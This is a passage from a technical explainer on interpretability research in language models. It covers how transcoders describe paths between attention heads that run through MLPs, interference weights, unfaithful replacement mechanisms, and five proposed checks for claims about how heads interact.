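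This evidence shows that an MLP can compute something essential between two heads, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens. The tasks also aren't a random sample. The Google DeepMind team picked athletes because it expected the model to have to combine the tokens of a name, and Wang and colleagues picked a task that depends on moving information between tokens.

Even a representative set of tasks would need to be tested in several models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks in three models with about one billion active parameters. No two of the 12 task-model combinations depended mainly on the same kind of head to a similar extent. On the indirect object task, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B. Since models can solve the same task with such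 different heads, the share of the heads' influence on each other that passes through MLPs may differ just as much.

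## Writing out the path through an MLP with a transcoder

Path patching can measure how much an MLP matters between two heads, but it doesn't describe what the MLP does to the signal. On the direct path, a fixed product of weight matrices provides that description. A transcoder makes a similar description possible for paths through an MLP. It is a wide network that imitates an MLP layer while keeping most of its hidden units inactive on any one token.

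### Why neurons and autoencoder features are not enough

An ordinary MLP already has fixed vectors in its weights. If a neuron reads along r and writes along w, the V-composition path from head 1 through that neuron to head 2 is OV₂ · w · rᵀ · OV₁, multiplied by the current slope of the neuron's GeLU. Only the slope depends on the prompt, but it is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every neuron contributes something on every prompt. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can know that a neuron is active without knowing what it is passing on.

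Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide units that are easier to interpret. An SAE has one wide hidden layer and learns to reproduce a model's activations at one point using only a few hidden units at a time. These units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. A researcher can train one SAE before an MLP and another after it, but this doesn't explain how the MLP turns one set of features into the other. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is usually a mixture of very many neurons, so the link between two features still runs through all of those neurons' nonlinearities. The usual estimate of the link is

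z · ∂z′/∂z,

where z is the activation of the feature before the MLP and z′ that of the feature after it. Both factors change with the prompt.

Suppose a patch on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. From that patch alone, we can't tell whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames activate it on other prompts. Averaging over many prompts shows the general tendency but hides how important the connection is on any particular prompt.

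### What a transcoder computes

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

- z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
- TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the normalised residual stream that the MLP reads, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is feature i's encoder vector, eᵢ, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder vector, dᵢ. The transcoder's output is a bias plus the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

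Training adjusts only the transcoder, and minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of all activations).

The squared term trains the transcoder to imitate the MLP, while the other term pushes activations towards zero. The constant λ sets the trade-off between them.

The transcoder has the same form as the MLP it replaces, but its nonlinearity is less of a problem because its hidden units are sparse. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that sparsity makes these units interpretable, which gives the fixed connections between them a meaning. An active feature i in one layer adds zᵢ · (eⱼ · dᵢ) to the input of feature j in a later layer. The dot product is the same on every prompt, a property they call "edge invariance". If feature i is the main reason feature j is active on one prompt, it will probably also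 activate j on other prompts where i is active, unless something else suppresses j.

Researchers usually evaluate a transcoder on sparsity and faithfulness. They measure sparsity as the average number of active features per token, and faithfulness as the increase in the language model's loss on ordinary text when the transcoder replaces the MLP. A transcoder that increases the loss only slightly imitates the MLP well on average, but it could still miss a signal that one head sends to another on rare prompts.

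### From the first transcoders to those in use now

Dunefsky and colleagues carried out the first detailed evaluation in 2024. They trained transcoders on 60 million tokens for GPT-2 small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each transcoder had 32 features per dimension of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, that is 24,576 features per layer, or eight per MLP neuron.

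At a given sparsity, the transcoders raised the model's loss no more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output did. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

They also rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method. Among the interpretable features, 16 of the SAE's and 6 of the transcoder's appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with about 44 active per token.

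A plain transcoder with few active features has a built-in limitation. While a given set of features stays active, the transcoder's output is a linear function of its input, and the rank of that function can't exceed the number of active features. An MLP's response typically has a much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a learned matrix that acts on every input:

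W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + W_skip · x + b_dec.

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty. To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge which of 100 text excerpts activated the feature. Half of the excerpts did, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | k | Score: SAE | Transcoder | Skip | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip |
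|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoders were easier to interpret than the SAEs but less faithful, while the skip transcoders were better on both measures. The plain transcoder's loss also went up when it had more active features, although more active features should have made it more accurate. Its training may not have gone well, so the two results for plain transcoders are weak evidence about transcoders in general.

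*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs on a model designed so that each MLP output is a sparse combination of known vectors. The transcoder outperformed the SAE on every measure in every configuration tested, even though its task is harder. A transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE is given the output and only has to find a sparse code for it.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes another version, the cross-layer transcoder, developed at Anthropic. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs, with a separate decoder vector for each. The 30-million-feature transcoder in the Dallas example was of this type. The largest one for a smaller 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all of that model's MLPs, the top next token matched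 the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's error on that prompt and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features work the way the MLPs do. The error terms have no inputs in the resulting graph, so the graph doesn't show any influence a head has through them.

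Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs, but they make it harder to tell how many MLPs a signal passes through. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known circuit, these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. Common sparsity penalties can reward this replacement. A per-layer transcoder is better for studying the MLPs between heads because each of its features belongs to one MLP.

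Per-layer transcoders are now available for fairly large open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that finds feature circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Their transcoders for Qwen-3 cover models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and have 163,840 features per layer, for a total of 4.6 million in the smallest model (28 layers) and 6.6 million in the largest (40 layers). Mao and colleagues used these transcoders, along with Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for two Gemma 3 models.

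*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used the Qwen-3 transcoders to study sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model usually continues correctly with "an", and features for "accountant" are already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker with all other features frozen, so much of the influence must pass through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". This is the same comparison as freezing versus recomputing the MLPs between two heads, but for individual features.

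### From one head to another through a feature

Suppose an MLP lies between head 1 and head 2, and a per-layer transcoder replaces it. Let v be the average of the residual stream over the positions that head 1 attends to, weighted by its attention. Head 1 then writes OV₁ · v. For V-composition with the attention patterns held fixed, the path through feature i has four steps:

1. The encoder vector reads the stream. Head 1's share of the feature's input is eᵢᵀ · OV₁ · v, which is a single number.
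2. The ReLU acts on the total input, including the bias and what every other component adds. If the total is negative, the feature is inactive and passes nothing on. If it is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so head 1's share is unchanged too.
3. The feature writes its decoder vector. Head 1's share of this is dᵢ · eᵢᵀ · OV₁ · v.
4. Head 2 applies its own OV matrix to what the feature wrote, and moves the result to a new position in proportion to its attention.

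Adding up all the active features and including the direct path gives

OV₂ · OV₁ + sum over active i of OV₂ · dᵢ · eᵢᵀ · OV₁.

Dunefsky and colleagues don't write out this sum for a pair of heads, but it follows from their published formulas. They trace a connection backwards, starting with a vector g along which a later component reads. Going back through a head replaces g with α · OVᵀ · g, where α is the attention that the head pays to the source position. Going back through an active feature replaces g with (g · dᵢ) · eᵢ. Applying these rules to head 2, feature i and head 1 in turn gives

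α₁ · α₂ · (gᵀ · OV₂ · dᵢ) · OV₁ᵀ · eᵢ,

which contains the same product of weights as the sum above.

Each matrix OV₂ · dᵢ · eᵢᵀ · OV₁ is the same for every input. The prompt determines what head 1 reads, how much the two heads attend to each position, which features are active, and the normalisation scales. The direct path has one normalisation scale between the heads, while a path through one MLP has two, because the MLP and head 2 each normalise the residual stream before reading it. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the scales from the lengths of the vectors before and after normalisation, and treat them as constants.

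In the earlier example of two heads with no direct connection, head 1 writes only along the first axis and head 2 reads only along the third. Suppose each does so with strength 2. If a feature reads the first axis with weight 1.5 and writes along the third with weight 0.5, the path through it has strength 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't.

The same calculation can rank every feature for a given pair of heads without running the model. The matrix for one feature has rank one, and its Frobenius norm is ‖OV₂ · dᵢ‖ · ‖OV₁ᵀ · eᵢ‖. Like Wang's scores for neurons, this norm measures potential connectivity. Finding out whether the feature is active when head 1 writes to it still requires running the model on prompts.

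Like the credit in UNPACK, head 1's share of this sum can differ from the effect of removing the head. Removing it could activate features that head 1 had been suppressing, and these don't appear in the sum.

A skip transcoder adds one more term, OV₂ · W_skip · OV₁. Like the direct path, this term doesn't depend on which features are active. It is harder to interpret because it isn't made of features, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work.

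### Paths through several MLPs

If the signal passes through feature i in one MLP and feature j in a later one, the path becomes

OV₂ · dⱼ · (eⱼ · dᵢ) · eᵢᵀ · OV₁.

The middle factor is a single number, the fixed connection between the two features. Each further MLP adds another such number. Every feature in the chain must be active for the signal to pass along the path. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, likewise describes paths through MLPs alone as fixed products of encoder and decoder vectors. Each of its graphs applies to only one prompt because the attention patterns come from that prompt.

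For all the paths between two heads, write T for the sum of dᵢ · eᵢᵀ over a layer's active features, and I for the identity matrix, which stands for going around the MLP. Between duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9, the complete V-composition is

OV₂ · (I + T₆) · (I + T₅) · (I + T₄) · (I + T₃) · OV₁.

Multiplying out the brackets gives 16 products, one for each path between these heads. Most of these paths contain many chains of features. If each MLP had 44 active features, there would be 45⁴, or about 4.1 million, ways to get from one head to the other, including the direct path.

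Nobody can inspect that many chains, so Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from the feature to be explained, calculates how much every earlier feature and head contributed to it, and keeps the largest contributions. It then extends each remaining path backwards in the same way. The search finds strong individual chains, but it could miss a connection spread over thousands of weak ones.

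Published feature graphs don't usually show which heads a signal passed through. In the graphs by Ameisen and colleagues, an arrow between two features sums every linear route between them, including routes through different heads and through chains of heads. The formula for two heads avoids this problem because it specifies the heads in advance.

### Explaining where the later head attends

So far the attention patterns have been fixed, which limits the formulas to V-composition. In K-composition, head 1 writes at a position s that head 2 may attend to from a later position t. Through feature i, it adds

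x(t)ᵀ · QK₂ · dᵢ · eᵢᵀ · OV₁ · v

to head 2's attention score, apart from the normalisation scales. For Q-composition, head 1's signal enters on the left of QK₂ instead of the right. Either way, the expression still contains the whole residual stream at the other position, so the weights alone don't determine how much the feature changes the score.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, deal with this by breaking down both sides. They write the stream at each position as a sum of active features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the score then gives one term for each pair of components, with one from the query side and one from the key side. For a pair of features, the term is

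zⱼ · zₖ · (fⱼᵀ · QK₂ · fₖ),

where fⱼ and fₖ are the vectors that the features write. The factor in brackets is input-invariant. With 100 active features at each position, there are 102² = 10,404 terms, which researchers sort by size.

The terms add up to the exact attention score, but a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low. Kamath and colleagues could list the negative terms at every position but had no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix between query and key depend on where the tokens are, so the factor in brackets is fixed only for a given pair of positions.

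Ge and colleagues had used the same kind of decomposition in GPT-2 small the year before, on the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", induction head 5.1 attends to the first "M" and copies it. The largest terms in its attention score pair a query feature for "Web" with a key feature that means the previous token was "Web". The key feature comes mainly from head 2.2.

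This is K-composition between heads 2.2 and 5.1. The main key features belong to the layer 2 attention output, not to an MLP, so head 5.1 reads this part of head 2.2's signal directly. The query features come from MLPs 0 and 1. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a decomposition into features can separate the direct path from the MLP-mediated ones.

Kamath and colleagues examined a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier graph for this prompt showed that information had moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model had attended to that "Sally".

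The new method traced two stages. At the word "Sally", a small group of heads attends to the previous word because query features for first names match key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads mark "Sally" as following "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their queries match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, the researchers took the 3–10% of heads that contributed most and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in what these heads used to compute their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, probably because other heads normally compensate.

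The result is good evidence that these features guide the later heads' attention, but the experiment didn't test whether an MLP helped to produce them. Recognising the name of an aunt requires combining "this is a first name" with "the previous word was Aunt", which an MLP could do.

The number of possible chains of attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of using transcoders, so each arrow in their graph crosses only one layer. The graph shows which heads carry a signal, but the connections through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study. The researchers also considered combining transcoders with SAEs on the attention outputs, which would avoid that problem, but found that errors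 built up across layers.

### The greater-than circuit

The most detailed use of transcoders on a known circuit involves the year-completion task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Hanna, Liu and Variengien measured the total probability of two-digit years after the start year minus the total probability of the other two-digit years. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on this measure.

They found that several heads attend from the final token to the start year and copy the year to the final token. MLPs 8 to 11 then use it to make later years more likely. When only the circuit's paths received the original prompt and all other paths received a prompt in which the war starts in year 01 of the century, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of its normal value.

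Patching MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits lowered the score by 56%, compared with 16% for its contribution through MLP 11. For MLP 8, the direct contribution accounted for 14% and the contribution through later MLPs for 39%, so it mainly prepares information for later MLPs.

Inside MLP 10, patching most individual neurons had almost no effect, and no neuron computed greater-than by itself. A neuron can only make one fixed pattern of logits stronger or weaker, while the right pattern depends on the start year. The ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of the right answer.

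Dunefsky and colleagues returned to MLP 10 with transcoders, using 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". On one prompt, their search gave the highest attribution to MLP 10 features that received their input through head 9.1. The earlier study also found this head important, but emphasised its input to MLP 9, whose output MLP 10 uses.

They then used the weights to find out what these MLP 10 features respond to in general. For feature i of MLP 0 and feature j of MLP 10, the fixed connection through head 9.1 is

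eⱼᵀ · OV₉.₁ · dᵢ.

To interpret the MLP 0 features, they took the dot product of each encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This shows which tokens would activate the feature most strongly on their own. For the MLP 0 features with the strongest connections, the top tokens included two-digit numbers. GPT-2's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and only 100 two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. They used the prompts to choose which head and which MLP 10 features to examine, but calculated the connections from the weights.

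The three MLP 10 features that varied most across the prompts have roles that are easy to describe. Each responds to a range of start years and makes the years after that range more likely. Like a neuron, a feature can only scale one fixed pattern of logits, so it takes several features to cover all the start years.

To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by how much their activations varied across the prompts. They kept the top k and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, sharply reduced performance. This feature raises the logits of all years about equally, so it doesn't help distinguish valid years from invalid ones. Performance improved when they left it out, although even the full transcoder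 didn't match the original MLP.

The harmful feature shows that variation across prompts is a poor guide to usefulness. The comparison may also favour the transcoder. It has eight times as many features as MLP 10 has neurons and is trained to use only a few at a time, so its shorter list is partly to be expected. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average output, which could do damage unrelated to comparing years. Replacing the unused units with their averages would be a fairer test.

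The circuit runs from MLP 0 through head 9.1 to MLP 10 and then to the logits, so it has a head between two MLPs rather than an MLP between two heads. It shows that an encoder vector can reveal what an MLP reads from a head, but it doesn't include the next step, where a later head reads the decoder vector. In GPT-2 small, only the heads in layer 11 come after MLP 10.

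## Checking which parts of a transcoder account hold for every input

Dunefsky and colleagues argue that the fixed weights in a transcoder path show how an MLP behaves across all inputs, and Ge and colleagues make a similar claim for what they call edge invariance. The connections between features are the same on every prompt, but a connection can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another, so the weights alone don't determine how much one head influences another.

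### One feature with three inputs

Dunefsky and colleagues assume that the later feature is active, so their formula can ignore its ReLU. Suppose a feature has a bias of −1 and head A adds 1.0 to its input. The table shows what happens when other components add 0.5, 2.0 or −1.0.

| From elsewhere | Total input | Activation with A | Activation without A | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
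| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, and so is the amount head A adds. The formula for two heads, which sums over active features, attributes 1.0 to A in the first two rows and 0 in the third. In the first row, 1.0 is twice the feature's activation.

The weights do limit the effect. A ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease and never enlarges a change, so whenever head A adds 1.0 to this feature's input, the activation rises by between 0 and 1.0.

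Other activation functions give weaker guarantees. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders use JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a head that adds 0.1 to an input of 0.35 raises the activation from 0 to 0.45. The skip transcoders use TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, so by activating one feature, a head can switch off another that it has no connection to.

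Ge and colleagues measured a similar variation in GPT-2 small. One feature in the attention output of layer 1 is active inside square brackets. Its main input comes from an MLP 0 feature that responds to "[", and arrives mostly through head 1.1. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", that input equals 104% of the feature's activation at "1" and 103% at "2", but 314% at "3". By then the inner bracket has closed, and a feature for "]" contributes negatively through the same head. At "3", negative inputs cancel about two thirds of the positive one, although the weights are the same as at "1".

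### What else depends on the prompt

Head A's contribution of 1.0 depends on its attention to the token it reads. If that attention falls from 0.5 on one prompt to 0.1 on another, the contribution falls to 0.2. With 0.5 from elsewhere, the feature's input is then −0.3, so the feature does not activate.

As in the "Aunt Sally" example, an account that holds attention patterns fixed can miss the most important step. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, their graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Further interventions pointed to three features that mark the correct option, and the researchers suspect that later heads use these features to determine where they attend.

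Layer normalisation divides everything the feature reads from the residual stream by the same number, but the feature's bias stays at −1. Suppose another component writes a large vector in directions the feature doesn't read, and this doubles the standard deviation of the stream. Head A's contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the rest falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The total input is now −0.25, so the feature switches off.

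The transcoder also leaves an error, the difference between its output and the MLP's. In Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoders, the normalised error averaged about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. More of a particular explanation can be missing than these averages suggest. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from two kinds of transcoder with 10 million features each. With the cross-layer transcoder, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, compared with only 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error terms.

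Finally, a transcoder depends on its training data. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on web text in stretches of 128 tokens and measured its accuracy on the same kind of text, which gives little evidence of how accurate it would be on long documents or computer code. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) raises the same concern about sparse autoencoders and related methods. Ameisen and colleagues saw an extreme case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the source of the features that led the model to refuse.

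### Large weights between features that are never active together

The fixed weights can be misleading because a transcoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features per layer, which all read from and write to a stream with only 768 dimensions. Their vectors can't all be perpendicular, so nearly every feature has some connection to every later one. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the cosine between two of them would typically be about 0.036, but several of the 604 million pairs between two layers would exceed 0.2 by chance.

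A large weight may join two features that are never active on the same text, in which case it normally has no effect. Researchers call this interference. Ameisen and colleagues looked at 1,000 features in the 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens. Even among the top millionth of positive weights, many joined features that were never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games had no clear relation to games.

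In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in small networks that squeeze many features into few dimensions. In one network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The note, which is explicitly preliminary, also explains that Anthropic turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid interference.

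In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found interference in a trained transformer. They took a one-layer model without normalisation, replaced its MLP with a transcoder, and wrote out about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, measured whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse.

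The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The connection doesn't involve a transcoder, so badly chosen features can't be the cause. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour Chinese characters and punctuation.

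Another feature in the same model responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two inputs almost exactly cancel. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position.

### Correcting the weights with activation statistics

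To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Let V be the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, and let a be a feature's activation. They use two versions:

- expected attribution = V × average of aᵢ, counted as zero wherever j is inactive
- target-weighted attribution = V × average of (aᵢ · aⱼ) / average of aⱼ

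Suppose feature j is active on two tokens in a ten-token text, with activations 1 and 4. One earlier feature has a weight of 3.0 to j but is active only on other tokens, so it scores 0 on both measures. A second earlier feature has a weight of 0.5 to j and an activation of 2 on both of j's tokens. Its expected attribution is 0.5 × (2 + 2)/10 = 0.2, and its target-weighted attribution is 0.5 × (2 × 1 + 2 × 4)/(1 + 4) = 1.0.

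With the second measure, many more of the strongest connections to the game-naming feature made sense. But the corrected score is no longer the same for every input. On a different set of ten tokens, the first feature could be active alongside j and outrank the second. If the text includes no medical writing, all connections between purely medical features get a score of 0.

The correction also can't distinguish suppression from interference. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0, just as interference does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. Removing the familiarity features could change the answer a great deal, but neither correction would give the connection any weight.

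Another solution is to study a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining weights were easy to interpret. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features for answers ending in 5. This account uses the uncorrected weights, but it covers only addition problems.

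Filtering may not make the weights simple enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of weights with the least effect on predictions, which raised the model's loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Yet nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average, and keeping 99% of the total benefit would require an estimated 13.6% of all weights, or about 45 million for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

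Whether to remove interference depends on the claim being made. Olah and colleagues point out that interference weights are real connections in the model, and mention a hypothesis that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Two features that never occur together in ordinary text might appear together in such an input. Someone explaining normal behaviour can reasonably leave out the connection between them, but a claim about every possible input has to include it.

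### Matching the output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output perfectly on its training data but compute it differently from the MLP, in which case its features give a wrong account of how the MLP works. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example.

The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with the first three inputs set to 1 and all others set to 0. The transcoder learned an additional feature, absent from the original network, that detects this point and outputs the whole answer for it.

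This matters for attention heads, as an example with just the first three inputs shows. Suppose the additional feature has encoder (1, 1, 1), bias −2 and decoder (1, 1, 1), and no other feature is active here. When all three inputs equal 1, both networks return (1, 1, 1). If we remove a head that supplied half of the first input, the inputs become (0.5, 1, 1). The original network then returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 0.5 and the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Removing the head therefore changes one output of the original network but all three outputs of the transcoder.

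The sparsity penalty causes the additional feature to appear. The penalty is lower with one active feature than with three, and the total reduction grows with how often the data point is repeated. Language models are also trained on repeated text and may memorise some of it, so finding such a feature in a transcoder doesn't show whether the model has one too.

Olah proposes making the transcoder match both the MLP's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. Comparing all the responses would take too much computation, but comparing them along random directions takes little. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. The match probably shouldn't be perfect, because some of an MLP's responses result from interference. Olah presents this as an early experiment.

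The toy example involves only one layer, so per-layer transcoders can fail in the same way. But they are more constrained than cross-layer transcoders, because each must reproduce the output of its own MLP after a single nonlinear step. This constraint rules out the shortcut in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, where a cross-layer transcoder reproduced a two-step computation without using any second-layer features.

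### Identifying features before seeing their examples

Dunefsky and colleagues provide the best evidence that the weights are informative, in a series of blind tests. They picked random features from MLP 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each responds to without seeing any text that activates it. They could use anything computed from the weights, as well as activations and circuits on prompts identified only by number. This guards against the common mistake of looking at examples first and then finding a circuit that fits them.

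For feature 355, the researchers started with a prompt that strongly activated it. Two MLP 0 features contributed heavily at the current token, and the researchers could see from the weights that both respond to semicolons. Other contributions came from earlier tokens through attention heads, including those of a feature for years, a feature for opening brackets, and a layer-6 feature whose strongest inputs respond to surnames. The researchers guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". When they looked at the text, the examples that activated it most were semicolons in citations.

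Many of those examples also had a comma before the year, which wasn't part of the circuit. A test showed that the comma had little effect. In the original model, the feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, it was 4.9 in both cases. The replacement correctly showed that the comma mattered little, but it cut the feature's activation by more than half.

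Other features were harder to interpret. The weights for feature 235 linked it to "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the researchers expected it to respond to past-tense words for catching. It responded only to "caught", mainly in phrases such as "He was caught". The table shows how much of this distinction remains when transcoders replace the earlier MLPs.

| Prompt | Activation in the original model | With transcoders |
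|---|---|---|
| "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The original feature barely responds to the second phrase, but with transcoders its activation on that phrase is more than half its activation on the first. Any account built from these transcoders would miss most of what makes the feature selective. For feature 479, the third case, the connections pointed to words such as "estimated" and "total", and the researchers failed to identify the feature.

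These tests show that fixed weights can lead to correct predictions about text nobody has looked at. The weights weren't enough on their own, though, because the researchers needed activations from real prompts to choose which connections to follow. In the semicolon case they also knew which MLP 0 features were active, and these often reveal the word itself. Dunefsky and colleagues recognised this problem and ran six of their studies, including the failed one, without that information.

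In the semicolon study, feature 355 did the same job on two citation prompts, but information about the year reached it through head 5.6 on the first and head 2.9 on the second. An explanation of how particular heads interact that is based on one prompt may therefore be wrong on another.

### Five checks for a claim about two heads

Suppose someone claims that head 1 influences head 2 through a few transcoder features of the MLP between them. The following checks test this claim in stages, starting with whether the transcoder responds correctly to head 1.

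1. Repeat the patching experiment with the transcoder in place of the MLP, and record how the transcoder's response changes head 2's attention scores or values.

2. Run the same patch with the original MLP and compare the two changes prompt by prompt. It isn't enough for the outputs to match before the patch, as the absolute-value example shows. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar comparison in the 18-layer model. One layer after a change, the responses of their replacement and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. Even with the best possible rescaling, a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained.

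3. Use the weights to predict the effect on new prompts before running them. The prediction should say when the features will be active as well as which way they will push head 2. The new prompts should include some where the path ought to be closed and some unlike the transcoder's training data. For a chain of two features, a simple test of edge invariance is to count how often the first is active but the second isn't.

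4. Suppress the named features in the original model. This means subtracting their contributions from the MLP's output and checking how much of head 1's influence on head 2 disappears. Suppressing the same number of other active features provides a comparison. The strength of the intervention matters, because Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change the model's answer. A result that needs such a push is weaker evidence than one from setting the features to zero.

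5. Report the error term, including how it changes under the patch. Write x for the MLP's original input, x′ for its input after the patch, and e for the MLP's output minus the transcoder's. Then

MLP(x′) − MLP(x) = [TC(x′) − TC(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)].

The last bracket is the part of head 1's influence that the features don't explain. In the earlier example, the MLP's response raised an attention score by 1.1. If the transcoder's response raises it by 0.8, the remaining 0.3 comes from the error. Adding the original error back as a constant sets this bracket to zero, which hides the unexplained part.

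An account can easily pass the fourth check for the wrong reason. A feature's direct effect on what a later component reads follows from the decoder vector, so subtracting the feature will almost always produce the predicted direct change. Ameisen and colleagues note that in their own experiments, only the effects further along the chain were a real test. For two heads, the informative measurements are therefore of later effects, such as whether head 2 attends to a different token or the model's answer changes.

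### MLPs whose weights need no transcoder

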